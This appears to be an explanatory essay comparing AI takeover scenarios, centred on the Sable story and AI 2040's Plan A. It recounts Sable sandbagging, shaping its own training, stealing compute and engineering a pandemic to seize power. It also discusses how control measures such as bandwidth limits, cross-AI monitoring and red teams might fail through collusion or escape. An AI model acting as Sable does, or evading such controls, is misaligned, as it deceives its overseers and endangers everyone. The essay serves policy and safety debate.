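Sable's misalignment is similar to Agent-4's, but Galvanic gets no clear warning. The company has several methods for stopping its AIs from planning an escape and has tested them on earlier models. After about an hour, however, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that these methods no longer detect such plans. The story therefore departs from AI 2027 by having no equivalent of OpenBrain's memo, leak and committee vote.

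Sable knows that Galvanic will train it the next day, which will strengthen whatever thoughts led to correct answers. While it solves some of the problems, it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants future copies to have. The engineers are pleased with the results and train those thoughts into the model themselves. Sable could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, but holds back to avoid attention.

The table follows the plot as told in SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book.

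| Stage | What people give Sable | What Sable takes |
|---|---|---|
| Overnight test | 200,000 chips for 16 hours | Influence over its own training |
| Release to companies | Access to corporate networks | A copy of itself, and 2,000 chips paid for by theft, fraud or blackmail, or diverted from existing data centres |
| Release of Sable-mini to the public | Contact with people everywhere, and wages for remote work | Control of Sable-mini's design, and influence over rival companies |
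| Plague | Every advanced chip in the world, and the jobs of the dead | The decision about whom to save |

Sable steals the means to act independently, but people give it most of its power. The 2,000 chips it first acquires are 1% of the number Galvanic used in the test. The largest handoff comes after Sable designs a virus that feels like a mild cold and causes 12 kinds of cancer about a month later. Sable-mini can design a cure for an individual patient in an hour, so the world devotes all its chips to running it. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. With so many workers gone, nobody resists automation any more, and robots replace the dead.

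Each of these decisions is reasonable for people who don't know where the virus came from. They could still switch off the chips, but their patients would die. In AI 2027 officials keep Agent-5 because it makes life better, whereas here people depend on Sable for their survival.

Sable needs people too, at first, to keep the power stations and data centres running. It also puts off making itself much smarter, because more training might change its goals. After three years it understands its own mind well enough to improve it safely, and it quickly becomes superintelligent. It then no longer needs people, and humanity dies out, either because Sable kills people deliberately or because its reactors boil the oceans. Humanity also goes extinct in AI 2027's race ending, but there people hand over the economy and the army without a plague forcing them to.

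### Does the theft make the story weaker?

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander calls the Sable story unnecessarily dramatic. He objects most to the technique that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more chips, an extra assumption that turns a gradual contest between many AIs into the sudden awakening of one. He suspects the story includes hacking and bioweapons to answer critics from 2005, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to put a dangerous AI in charge of the economy. He finds AI 2027's "boring" version more believable because in it people hand over the economy when it makes economic sense.

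Yudkowsky and Soares defend using a single AI in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the book's website. Their best guess is that AI will cross a threshold beyond which small differences have enormous effects, as in a nuclear reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 13% of its starting size after 100 rounds, while at 1.02 it grows sevenfold. They accept that there may be no such threshold and say their argument doesn't need one. They argue that several AIs would make the story harder to write and would still leave nothing for humans unless one of them already cared about us. Elara-3 already cares about humans in Veld's story, so the disagreement is mainly about how likely anyone is to build such an AI.

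The video series AI in Context retold the story without the special technique. In this version, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and retrains itself directly, much as a stronger version of current models might. This change answers part of Alexander's objection, but the story still depends on an AI becoming dangerous before anyone notices.

Others criticised the book for its lack of evidence. Collier, in Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, found that it did little to justify the sudden jump in ability the story depends on. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that it relies on vague theory, parables and fiction. Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction. They compare the situation to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where you can't foresee its moves but can be sure that you will lose. The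 comparison works if the AI is far stronger than people and playing against them. The story assumes that the AI is playing against people, so a reader who doubts that training would produce such an opponent has no reason to change their mind.

Galvanic could have avoided this outcome by connecting fewer chips. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a cautious enough company would shut Sable down at the first warning signs, try a few other ideas, and give up if the signs came back. They expect real companies to be less careful than Galvanic and to keep trying cleverer ideas until the warnings stop, as OpenBrain does with Agent-4 in the race ending of AI 2027.

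## AI 2040: what AI is allowed to decide before the handover

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which governments delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. By the mid-2030s AI does most of the work in America, advises voters and presidents, and researches how to make AI trustworthy. It runs in guarded data centres, and people can still switch it off.

Four of *AI 2040*'s six authors, Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo, also wrote *AI 2027*. The others are Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Hamamoto also notes that the authors recommend that governments carry out the plan and predict what would happen if governments did. The American president's wisdom is therefore an assumption, but readers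 can judge the events of the 2030s as a forecast.

AI 2040 is intended for American policymakers. Alexander, who wrote some passages but isn't listed as an author, describes Plan A in a post on Astral Codex Ten as a floor for other proposals. He says that when a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where that would eventually lead and whether it's as good as Plan A.

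### The choice in 2029

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 election, and the new president has to choose a policy in 2029. Plan A is a verified slowdown agreed with China. AI 2040 also sketches the alternatives, most of which lead to a much faster handoff.

Plan D is to keep racing. AI speeds up AI software research fivefold in early 2030, 25-fold by the middle of the year and 10,000-fold by early 2031. For what happens next, *AI 2040* refers readers to the race ending of *AI 2027*. In Plan C the leading company pauses briefly, until the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still move faster than China. Plan B is to sabotage China's programme, and as a result the president is under pressure by 2031 either to hand off to the AIs or to escalate towards war.

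| Plan | What happens | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Verified deal with China, open research | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotage of China, with the lead spent on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slowdown through American regulation alone | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
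| C | Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column shows the range of odds given by five of the authors, which Hamamoto takes from the scenario's supplement comparing the plans. Rodriguez and Cox give 5–20% for "Plan A (or something like it)". The looser wording may explain the higher range, and 3–15% is better for Plan A itself. All five authors consider Plan D the most likely, with estimates from 25% (Lifland) to 50% (Larsen).

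The other estimates are Lifland's medians, assuming that someone attempts each plan from early 2029. Lifland is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D, but not in the exact numbers. Estimates about alignment also differ widely between authors. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and Greenblatt gives 55%.

Even under Plan A, the five authors put the chance of a misaligned takeover at 19% to 30%. Greenblatt's earlier set of plans (2025) put the risk at only 7% for a Plan A that allowed ten years for safety work. Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover but only a 42% chance of a great future, which implies at least a 30% chance that people avoid a takeover but still end up with a future much worse than it could have been.

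Recommending Plan A could be worthwhile even though it probably won't happen. If campaigning for it moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 4.7 points (10% of the difference between 72% and 25%), which is a large gain if the estimates are anywhere near right. In a comment that thezvi reprinted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Greenblatt says the plan isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. Greenblatt also thinks it would help even if governments carried it out only partly or rather badly.

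AI 2040 also describes Plan S, which stops frontier development altogether. AI 2040 says Plan S might be better than Plan A, but expects it to collapse into another race within a decade or so, with less alignment research done in the meantime.

### A deal that takes away the reason to hurry

China accepts the American proposal because it has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The two governments still don't trust each other. In the first year they halt all new training, have the owners of large data centres declare their chips, and send inspectors to each other's sites. Existing models keep running, and devices attached to the hardware confirm that nobody is using the chips to train new ones.

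Research restarts in 2030 under rules that forbid an intelligence explosion. Companies must publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. The United States and China jointly raise the ceiling on how capable an AI may be.

Each side is confident that the other has hidden no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. The scenario's figures imply a world total of roughly 280 million H100-equivalents at that point (a unit based on an Nvidia chip), so 1% is 2.8 million. By 2034 the total is 60 billion. If the hidden stock hadn't grown, it would then be about 0.005% of the total, and a secret project would struggle to keep up with the legal ones.

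But if the deal collapsed in 2034, both countries could restart the race with about 200 times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that the team therefore wants the new data centres destroyed if the deal fails, to return everyone roughly to where they started. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily reach them. If America tried to seize the Chinese chips in Canada, China would destroy them first. The team also wants most progress to come from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall a leaked algorithm.

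In *AI 2027*, the main argument for keeping Agent-4 is that DeepCent is only two months behind. That argument no longer applies under Plan A. A company that stops to investigate a suspicious model doesn't fall hopelessly behind, because its competitors are under the same ceiling and have to publish what they learn. It also has less reason to adopt something like neuralese. Alexander argues that once safety matters more than speed, developers can keep their AIs' reasoning readable.

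The plan deals with economic rivalry between countries in a similar way. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)^10 ≈ 9.3). The countries therefore use tradable permits to limit growth to one doubling a year. They also divide up computing power and robots, with 35% going to America, 20% to China and 45% to the rest of the world.

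These permits limit how many AIs a country can run, but not how much authority each one has. A business with a fixed number of permits would still earn more if its AIs didn't have to wait for a human manager. The company in Hendrycks's story, which gradually lets AI run its advertising and then its budget, would probably do much the same under Plan A. The deal makes it much easier to refuse to let AI control AI research, but does little to slow delegation in ordinary business.

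Plan A reverses the order in *AI 2027*, partly deliberately, by letting AI spread through the economy while people still restrict the research that could make it superintelligent. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and thinks the world would be much better off if they automated them last.

### The pause at expert level

In 2035 AI matches or surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the participating countries stop making it more capable. They choose this level because such AIs could do an enormous amount of useful work but should still be weak enough to contain. The AIs would also be similar enough to today's that current alignment methods might mostly work on them.

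The pause applies only to capability, so the AI population keeps doubling once or twice a year. AIs and robots do about 85% of all labour by economic value in 2035, up from 20% in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Hamamoto, using the version online in October 2026, gives an employment rate of 17% in 2038, down from 52% in 2033. AI 2040 has been revised since its release, which may account for the difference. In either version, most adults live on a citizen's dividend, which the government funds from permit fees. The dividend rises from $45,000 a person in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035.

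The AIs also do scientific research, and Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035. Their most important role in decisions is giving advice. In AI 2040, today's forecasting tools develop into a large collection of AI advisers that voters, politicians and journalists consult about what a policy would do. If the advisers have earned people's trust, they can convince them that one policy would work and that another would leave most people poor or powerless.

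Alexander admits that this is the plan's "excuse" for a difficulty in the story. The country could use brilliant AIs to solve its problems, but the story still has to explain why its politicians would agree to do so.

### Why safety rests on containment

Nobody in the mid-2030s can prove that these AIs are aligned, so the safety case relies mainly on what researchers call control, meaning precautions that should prevent a disaster even if the AIs try to cause one.

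As a first, physical precaution, guards search people entering and leaving the data centres for storage devices, and the network connections are so slow that an AI would need decades to copy itself out. A 10-terabyte model, for example, would take 20 years to copy at about 127 kilobits a second, a little over twice the speed of a dial-up modem. That connection could carry about 2,600 words a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a data centre with millions of customers, so commercial sites would need some other way to check what leaves.

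Inside the data centres, AIs from other companies and countries watch everything each AI does and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. The monitors also read the AIs' written reasoning. This improves on OpenBrain's monitoring of Agent-4, but it depends on the reasoning staying readable and honest. The UK AI Security Institute's findings suggest that developers are already losing some of that readability and honesty.

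Red teams of people and AIs constantly try to break the security, with the AIs acting as if they were misaligned. Researchers also create a few genuinely misaligned AIs, under especially strict conditions, to test how well they can manipulate people or hack computers and whether that would be enough to escape.

The monitors could still fail together. In AI 2027, Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 come from rival countries and cooperate against both. Open research might make this more likely, because companies that copy each other's published methods could build AIs with the same flaws. But the AIs in Plan A would have to make any such bargain through channels that people and other AIs are watching.

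The plan's last resort is to negotiate with an AI that escapes containment. People would prepare to offer it a deal instead of treating it purely as an enemy. One reader worried that this would reward misaligned AIs and leave aligned ones with nothing. The AI Futures Project replied that it would want to reward aligned AIs too, and that the details need more research.

Another reader couldn't take seriously the idea that people could live with millions of human-level AIs for ten years and still have a choice about handing over power. The reply was that this probably depends on whether control can hold up to about the level of top experts, and whether researchers could then solve alignment within a couple of years. Governments should pause at a lower capability level if control fails sooner, and extend the pause if alignment takes longer. This is sensible as long as the red teams notice that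 control is failing before a misaligned AI exploits the failure.

### From contained AI to trusted AI

The plan is to develop trustworthy AIs with the help of AIs that people don't fully trust. In the early stages, researchers get what useful work they can out of the contained AIs and use it to align those AIs better. They aim for an AI that does honest alignment research, not just work that looks convincing. Once they have one, they can put billions of copies to work on the rest of the alignment problem. In Lifland's comparison, Plan A has about 200,000 times as much computing power for safety as Plan D.

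Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in ten years on their own. But he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, would solve it in a few years, since they would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking each year. The weak point is the transition from human to AI researchers, when people have to decide whether the AIs' research is honest while they still need the AIs' help to judge it. OpenBrain has the same difficulty with Agent-3. Plan A gives people years instead of weeks to make that judgement, and lets them stop without losing a race.

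In the best case, researchers replace today's AIs with a more mathematical kind and can prove things about its behaviour. They might prove that it is aligned, or at least that it would accept correction. In the chapters for 2038 and 2039, alignment becomes a science and people begin to trust AIs.

The plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely if this takes longer, but Alexander gives reasons on Astral Codex Ten to think it couldn't last fifty years. Arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project could also build dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a university might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors couldn't watch every university. Kokotajlo thinks people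 would probably solve alignment if they carried out Plan A really well, but doesn't expect them to solve it in time because they probably won't carry it out.

### Do people still decide in the 2030s?

People keep more authority in *AI 2040* than in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Governments set the capability ceiling, regulators approve or reject safety cases, and voters choose the people who do both. Many companies in many countries sell AIs of about the same quality, so a voter who distrusts one adviser can ask another. Kokotajlo compares the published information about an AI's training to the ingredient label on food. This information should make it hard for a company to sell advice with a hidden agenda, as the chief executive in Kastner's story does.

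Voters who take good advice from AIs keep their authority as long as they could recognise bad advice and refuse it. That gets harder as the AIs get faster. If AIs think 100 times as fast as people, a week of public debate gives them the equivalent of almost two years to prepare their arguments. People would need AI to summarise the evidence, explain the objections and check the other AIs' claims.

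An AI's good record on short-term questions is weak evidence that its advice on long-term ones is sound, as with Agent-3's advice to OpenBrain. People in the 2030s have to make many long-term decisions, such as which values the aligned AIs should have and how far the AIs should obey governments, follow the will of humanity or look for moral truths themselves. AIs would supply many of the arguments on every side.

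AI 2040 assumes that America makes only good choices, so it can't show whether voters would catch bad advice. Readers can't distinguish an adviser that persuades people to do the right thing from one that could persuade them to do anything.

The loss of paid work weakens people's position in another way. In Laine's scenario, governments neglect people once they no longer need them as workers and taxpayers. Under Plan A, the American government also gets much of its income from AI, and people have to rely on their votes to keep their share. AI 2040 seems to expect votes to matter a great deal. In 2035, Americans each get a dividend of about $1 million, while people outside the United States get an average of $9,000. AI 2040 calls this a concession to political reality and doesn't consider it fair. This suggests that it doesn't expect AI advice to make voters much more generous to people who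 can't vote in their elections. It also suggests that Americans' own income would be at risk if their votes stopped counting.

Taking authority back also becomes more disruptive every year. In 2030 the two governments could destroy their new data centres and lose little that people depend on. By 2037 the data centres do most of the country's work and fund almost everyone's income. The governments could still switch them off if the AIs misbehaved, but they would need to be very sure of the danger first. In the scenario, they keep this option until around 2040, when they hand over so much to AIs they now trust that people could no longer shut everything down.

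## AI 2040: the final handover and the dispute over it

In *AI 2040*, the pause at expert level ends around 2040. Researchers are by then very sure that the AIs are fully aligned, so governments give them authority that people can no longer overrule. Some critics doubt that anyone could ever be sure enough. Others think people should never hand over this authority, or object to the powers that governments would gain before the handover.

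### What the AIs receive

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander divides government into two layers. He writes that the AIs get the final say over the sovereignty layer, which includes nuclear weapons and anything else someone could use to start a war, seize power or break the US-China agreement. People keep the policy layer, so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions.

Somebody first has to choose the AIs' values. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values, or to leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs then settle any conflicts by bargaining in ways people can't understand. Relations between America and China could therefore depend on negotiations that neither government can follow.

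The AIs don't have to become superintelligent straight after the transfer. Making a superintelligence safe is harder than making an expert-level AI safe, and Alexander thinks people should give the AIs until 2100 if they say they need that long. In the story, they start an intelligence explosion soon after the transfer, but he says this is only to keep the plot moving. The AI Futures Project's introduction to the scenario puts superintelligence in 2040, so readers could easily mistake the transfer and the explosion for a single step.

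Other accounts describe a larger transfer. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* says people hand control to the AIs once they are certain the AIs are aligned, and it doesn't mention a policy layer that stays human. A member of the AI Futures Project wrote on the Alignment Forum that by this point "we should mostly be handing off to the AIs", and that the epilogue works out detailed solutions mainly to show what they might look like. In Alexander's post, which he calls personal opinion, an election in 2041 still decides who governs. It's unclear what the winner would have left to decide under the larger transfer.

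### Why not wait longer?

Once AI is trustworthy, the remaining dangers come from people. A general might attempt a coup, a government might cheat with hidden chips, or a war over Taiwan might end inspections. An aligned AI with the final say could prevent the worst of this, so each year that people keep control carries a risk that handing it over would remove. Alexander adds engineered pandemics, falling birth rates and increasingly dysfunctional politics, which AI might help with. Given these problems, he thinks a delay of decades could be justified, but not one of centuries.

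Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose the chance that the AIs are secretly misaligned starts at 10% and falls by a fifth each year as research continues. Suppose each year of waiting also adds one percentage point of risk from war, coups and everything else. After n years, the total risk in percentage points is roughly

10 × 0.8ⁿ + n

The first year of waiting removes 2 points of misalignment risk and adds 1 point of other risk, so it lowers the total risk. The fourth year removes 1.02 points, slightly more than the 1 point it adds, while the fifth removes only 0.82. The best choice is therefore to wait four years, which lowers the total from 10% to about 8.1%. Waiting ten years would raise it to 11.1%.

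Small changes to the assumptions give very different answers:

| Change to the example | Years worth waiting |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Waiting adds half a point a year | 7 |
| Waiting adds two points a year | 0 |
| Misalignment risk starts at 30% | 9 |
| Misalignment risk falls by only a tenth a year | 0 |

Nobody can measure any of these quantities, and even the plan's own authors differ widely on the risk of misalignment.

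The last row of the table also gives reason to doubt the method. If safety research is going slowly, the best choice under the formula is to hand over immediately, at a 10% risk of losing everything. This result follows from assuming that people will hand over eventually and that all disasters are equally bad. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could try again, whereas a hostile AI with final authority might not. If the other disasters are only a tenth as bad as a hostile AI takeover, the best choice in the original example is to wait 14 years before handing over.

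Alexander places the limit on waiting at the point where the falling risk from AI meets the rising risk from everything else. This happens to give the right answer in the original example, but if misalignment risk starts at 30%, the two risks meet before the end of the seventh year, even though it is worth waiting nine. The right limit depends on how fast each risk is changing, which is even harder to estimate than its size.

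Kokotajlo places less emphasis on timing. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says that the transfer is a choice, and that governments make it in the story because researchers have solved the relevant problems. If researchers hadn't solved them, governments could keep extending the pause.

### Could anyone know that the AIs are aligned?

Kokotajlo hopes that by the mid-2030s researchers will have AIs that are honest in practice, along with textbooks explaining which parts of the training made them so. He doesn't consider that enough for the long run, because such an AI would still be a neural network that might behave differently in untested situations or make a mistake when designing its successor. These AIs would therefore look for a more robust solution, ideally one with a mathematical proof. Kokotajlo thinks such a solution probably exists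 but accepts that there may be none.

Even a proof would cover only what its theorem states. Somebody would have to define "honest" or "accepts correction" mathematically, and a flawless proof could still offer little protection if the definition were poor.

Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people at MIRI expect the plan to fail earlier. They think officials will approve AIs that only seem aligned, so the honest AI researchers that everything else depends on will never exist. Soares, in a comment reprinted by thezvi, expects that people and AIs working together will settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be to back off, and that people would be unlikely to listen.

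Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is a similar one, in which regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe, most probably in the first years of the deal. He imagines America announcing that its safety case is strong enough to proceed to superintelligence. Other countries aren't convinced, but the danger seems too small to justify destroying data centres that the world economy depends on, so they do nothing and hope America is right. Governments with doubts about the 2040 transfer would be in much the same position.

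Even an honest and loyal AI could reason badly about moral questions. The member of the AI Futures Project who commented on the Alignment Forum called this a big concern. Making AIs good enough at philosophy may be very difficult, and the commenter wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. After the transfer, people could no longer reject a bad moral argument on matters where the AI has the final say. They could only try to persuade the AI to change its mind.

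Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. This is lower than the 19% to 30% that he and four co-authors gave for a misaligned takeover, but the 15% was a rough figure given in conversation, and he may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe. 80,000 Hours compares the gamble to playing Russian roulette with everyone, which has a similar risk of one in six, or about 17%. The AI Futures Project called the scenario "the least bad plan we currently know of" when launching it.

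### Can the two layers stay separate?

Alexander's example of the sovereignty layer is an easy case, in which someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason. A real crisis could be much less clear. For example, a president might postpone an election during a war, and the opposition might call it a coup. An AI that controls the missiles would have to decide whose orders are lawful, and so would help decide who governs.

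Foreign policy would also depend on the AI. A president's threat to retaliate works only if rivals believe the missiles would be launched. If everyone knows that an AI has the final say, the president can credibly make only the threats that the AI would carry out. The AI would also need a way to keep the missiles, because anyone who wanted them back could send soldiers. It would have to command stronger forces or rely on people who would side with it against their own government.

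In Alexander's account, humans still set policy because the aligned AIs "continue to let humans run" the policy layer. Humans have formal authority over policy, and effective authority for as long as the AIs allow it. In the post that reprints Soares's comment, thezvi writes that after this kind of transfer to AIs, humans have no leverage and their cooperation is irrelevant.

One reader quoted there, John Wittle, finds it unrealistic that people treat the AIs as adversaries until the end and then expect them to cooperate. Wittle wants people to show the AIs that humans can be trusted too. The objection would be strong if the AIs were bargaining partners with something to gain. But if they already hold the power, only their character restrains them, so that character has to be good before the transfer. Wittle could still be right that years of hostile treatment would affect it.

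### Would a revocable transfer be safer?

If a president can take back the missiles, anyone who overthrows the president can too. An AI meant to prevent coups therefore has to refuse at least some human orders, including orders to give up its role.

That doesn't mean it has to refuse all of them. Governments could allow several countries to cancel the transfer together after a year's notice. A sudden coup couldn't meet those conditions, but people could still correct an AI that turned out to be honest but mistaken. A hostile AI would ignore the clause, and a patient conspiracy might capture enough governments to use it. But people should make the transfer only if they are certain the AI is aligned, and such an AI should have no trouble accepting the clause.

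### 1a3orn: who decides, and who can watch?

The blogger 1a3orn, whose criticism the AI Futures Project calls constructive in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks the scenario leaves out half the deal. It explains at length how America and China would inspect each other's computing power and how each could destroy the other's, but includes very little on how they would settle a disagreement before either attacked. In one dispute, whether companies may use a training method depends on the opinion of a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power. 1a3orn doubts that leaders would make their economies so vulnerable to a rival without first agreeing on better rules for settling disputes.

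Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer signal, since radar can detect missiles in flight, while warnings of a dangerous AI would come from experts who often disagree. A government would therefore be less likely to destroy the data centres to stop a dangerous AI, as intended, and its rival would worry more that it might destroy them for some other reason.

A member of the project replied that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and would gladly accept a better design, and that in the meantime openness and the threat of destruction would still improve on the present situation. This is a reasonable defence of the 2029 deal, but it works less well for 2040, when someone has to declare the AIs aligned. If America is convinced and China isn't, the two governments need some way to decide whether the transfer goes ahead, and bargaining power is not evidence of whether the AIs are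 safe.

1a3orn also doubts that China would want the deal. America leads in AI by perhaps eight months, but China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else, and may not think it needs rescuing. The project member agreed that China would have less reason to sign if it caught up, but pointed out that America would then have more reason to.

1a3orn seems to object most strongly to the surveillance the plan would make possible. Taps on the data centres would make it technically easy for governments to read almost everything people do with AI, when people use AI for everything. Under the plan, only 100,000 H100-equivalents of consumer use worldwide come with a guarantee that companies store no data, compared with up to 100 billion without one, or one part in a million. The project member answered that surveillance would be worse in a race, and that Plan A would still work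 with much more private use and without its ban on new downloadable models.

### Krier: no master plan

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made nine objections to AI 2040. Several come from a distrust of big plans. He argues that governments usually write strategies that keep their options open, whereas AI 2040 fixes too much in advance. He would rather let societies work things out by trial and error, with special precautions for a few dangers such as engineered diseases. He also thinks past horrors came more often from states than from companies, and he fears what a government could do with network taps and the power to shut down most AI training.

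The AI Futures Project responded that its plan gives the world ten more years of trial and error. Companies would look for their own solutions to alignment, while regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research. The American government can already compel companies to cooperate and block the release of their models, and under Plan A the public could at least see what it was doing. A member of the project conceded in the discussion below *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that the plan gives governments a larger role than they have today, which is a downside for anyone who expects them to misuse the power. Some readers complained that the response had called ordinary disagreements misrepresentations.

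In *Plan A*, posted the day after the launch, Larsen (2026) asks the project's critics to work out any rival proposals as scenarios in similar depth.

Krier's most important point about the transfer is that *AI 2040* treats alignment as something researchers can solve once and for all. He quotes a passage set in 2037, in which people wonder whether the AIs have been lying all along and reassure themselves that the safety cases rule it out. The response defends describing AIs as having goals, as researchers at the leading companies also do, and notes that the scenario has many AIs with different goals. It doesn't really address whether alignment can ever be finished. Kokotajlo's distinction between AIs that are honest in practice and a robust solution comes closer, but someone must still decide when the solution is robust enough to trust AIs with the missiles.

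Much of the disagreement may be about how capable AI will become. Buterin, in comments reprinted by thezvi, observes that Plan A looks naive and threatening to people who think of AI as a normal technology, while people who expect superintelligence by 2030 find every alternative even more naive. Buterin doesn't know which view is right, and suggests that the two sides agree now on a list of triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and honour it, since people have already ignored so many supposed red lines.

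### Ngo and Davidson: how fast to go

Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before it came out, calls it an optimistic forecast and would prefer a slower handoff. He also finds it hard to tell which parts are meant as goals and which are there for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts the assumptions, and according to thezvi, the team would like a slower handoff too. Kokotajlo admitted to 80,000 Hours that the team could have made that distinction clearer.

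The team asked Alexander to stress that its recommendations are provisional and that it would advise going slower or faster if the balance of risks changed, so 2040 isn't a target. Ngo suggested removing the dates so that people would argue about the details instead of about 2040. But without dates, readers couldn't compare the harms of waiting with the benefits.

Tom Davidson worries about "dry tinder", the computing power that would speed up a new race if the deal collapsed and nobody had destroyed the data centres. He would ban new data centres but let software improve, so countries that broke the deal would need a long time to build more computing power. His proposal would also help if leaders kept approving dangerous projects they thought were safe, because they wouldn't destroy the chips those projects run on.

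Kokotajlo considers this a very reasonable alternative and would be very happy with it. He still prefers the published version, partly because algorithms are so hard to take back. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to break existing safety methods than more copies of the old kind are. Spare computing power also makes it easier to use safer but less efficient AI. If an AI that reasons in plain English needs ten times as much computing power as one that doesn't, a world that will have ten times the computing power within a year or two can run it.

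Davidson's version would make waiting less dangerous, because a failed deal would do less harm. In the invented example, halving the yearly risk extends the useful wait from four years to seven. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch thread guessed that heavy limits on the supply of computing power could alone add 15 to 30 years. The gain would be smaller if rapid software changes kept making the alignment research obsolete.

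### Refusing the handover

Some critics want a lasting halt, which *AI 2040* calls Plan S. Governments would stop companies from creating new frontier models but let them keep using existing ones. Kokotajlo expects that even under this halt, AI would change the world about as much as the internet did, over roughly twenty years.

One reader on the launch thread would go further, dissolving the AI laboratories and making it illegal to fund or train AI researchers. The reader put the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control at 98% if the laboratories continue much as they do now. Until a ban is possible, the reader would forbid researchers to publish new algorithms, which is nearly the opposite of Plan A's openness. The project replied that secrecy might slow research but would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if only the American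 and Chinese governments knew an efficient design for superintelligence, each could secretly run it.

Soares also favours Plan S, but he doesn't think attempting Plan A would be completely fatal. The attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

Kokotajlo's main argument against Plan S is that a new president could cancel it. A hidden project would also eventually catch up if legal projects stopped advancing, whereas under Plan A governments can adjust the pace of the legal projects to stay ahead. He told 80,000 Hours that evidence that deals can last for decades would be a strong argument for something like Plan S. He and its supporters disagree partly about how long governments keep promises and partly about how hard alignment is.

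Supporters of a long halt also have to say what people would do with the time. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch thread wanted to raise human intelligence first and let wiser people decide about AI. The commenter argued that we may be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. Kokotajlo replied that raising the whole world's intelligence that much is very unlikely even within 60 years, and that a few enhanced people might build superintelligence faster.

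*Pause at least after unipolarity* proposes a halt that could last for centuries, starting once a single power has something like a worldwide monopoly on force. Ideally, that power would be a peaceful coalition formed under Plan A, which could enforce the halt far better than two suspicious rivals. But the coalition's leaders would control the most powerful weapons in the world, and nobody could stop them if they abused that control. Alexander wants to give the sovereignty layer to AIs to remove this danger.

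### Can a long pause hold?

Any long pause could fail if someone found a way to build superintelligence with little computing power. The reader who wants to forbid publication thinks researchers will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which inspectors at the large data centres would miss. Another reader answered that roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. When a commenter on thezvi's post asked about a hidden project with a brain-like design, the reply was that sudden leaps using far less computing power than the leading models seem rare.

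Even a small yearly chance of such a discovery becomes large over a long enough period. A 1% yearly chance would add up to about 10% over a ten-year pause and 39% over fifty years. This is a bigger problem for a permanent halt than for Plan A, although an effective research ban would lower the yearly chance.

A pause on capability also does little to stop competition from pushing people to hand ordinary decisions to AI. thezvi argues that this puts the AIs in charge unless people can steer the process together, and that it can't be reversed. In *AI 2040*, AIs already do most of the work in 2035, five years before anyone offers them control of the missiles. A government that refused the formal transfer in 2040 would still govern a country that depends on AI for nearly everything else.

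## How the assumptions fare against forecasts, wargames and events

Most of these scenarios assume that AI will soon speed up its own development, that competition will make people reluctant to stop, and that developers won't be able to tell whether their AI is trustworthy. In 2025 critics focused on the first assumption, but by the end of 2026 it had held up better than the *AI 2027* team expected.

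### How AI 2027 got its date

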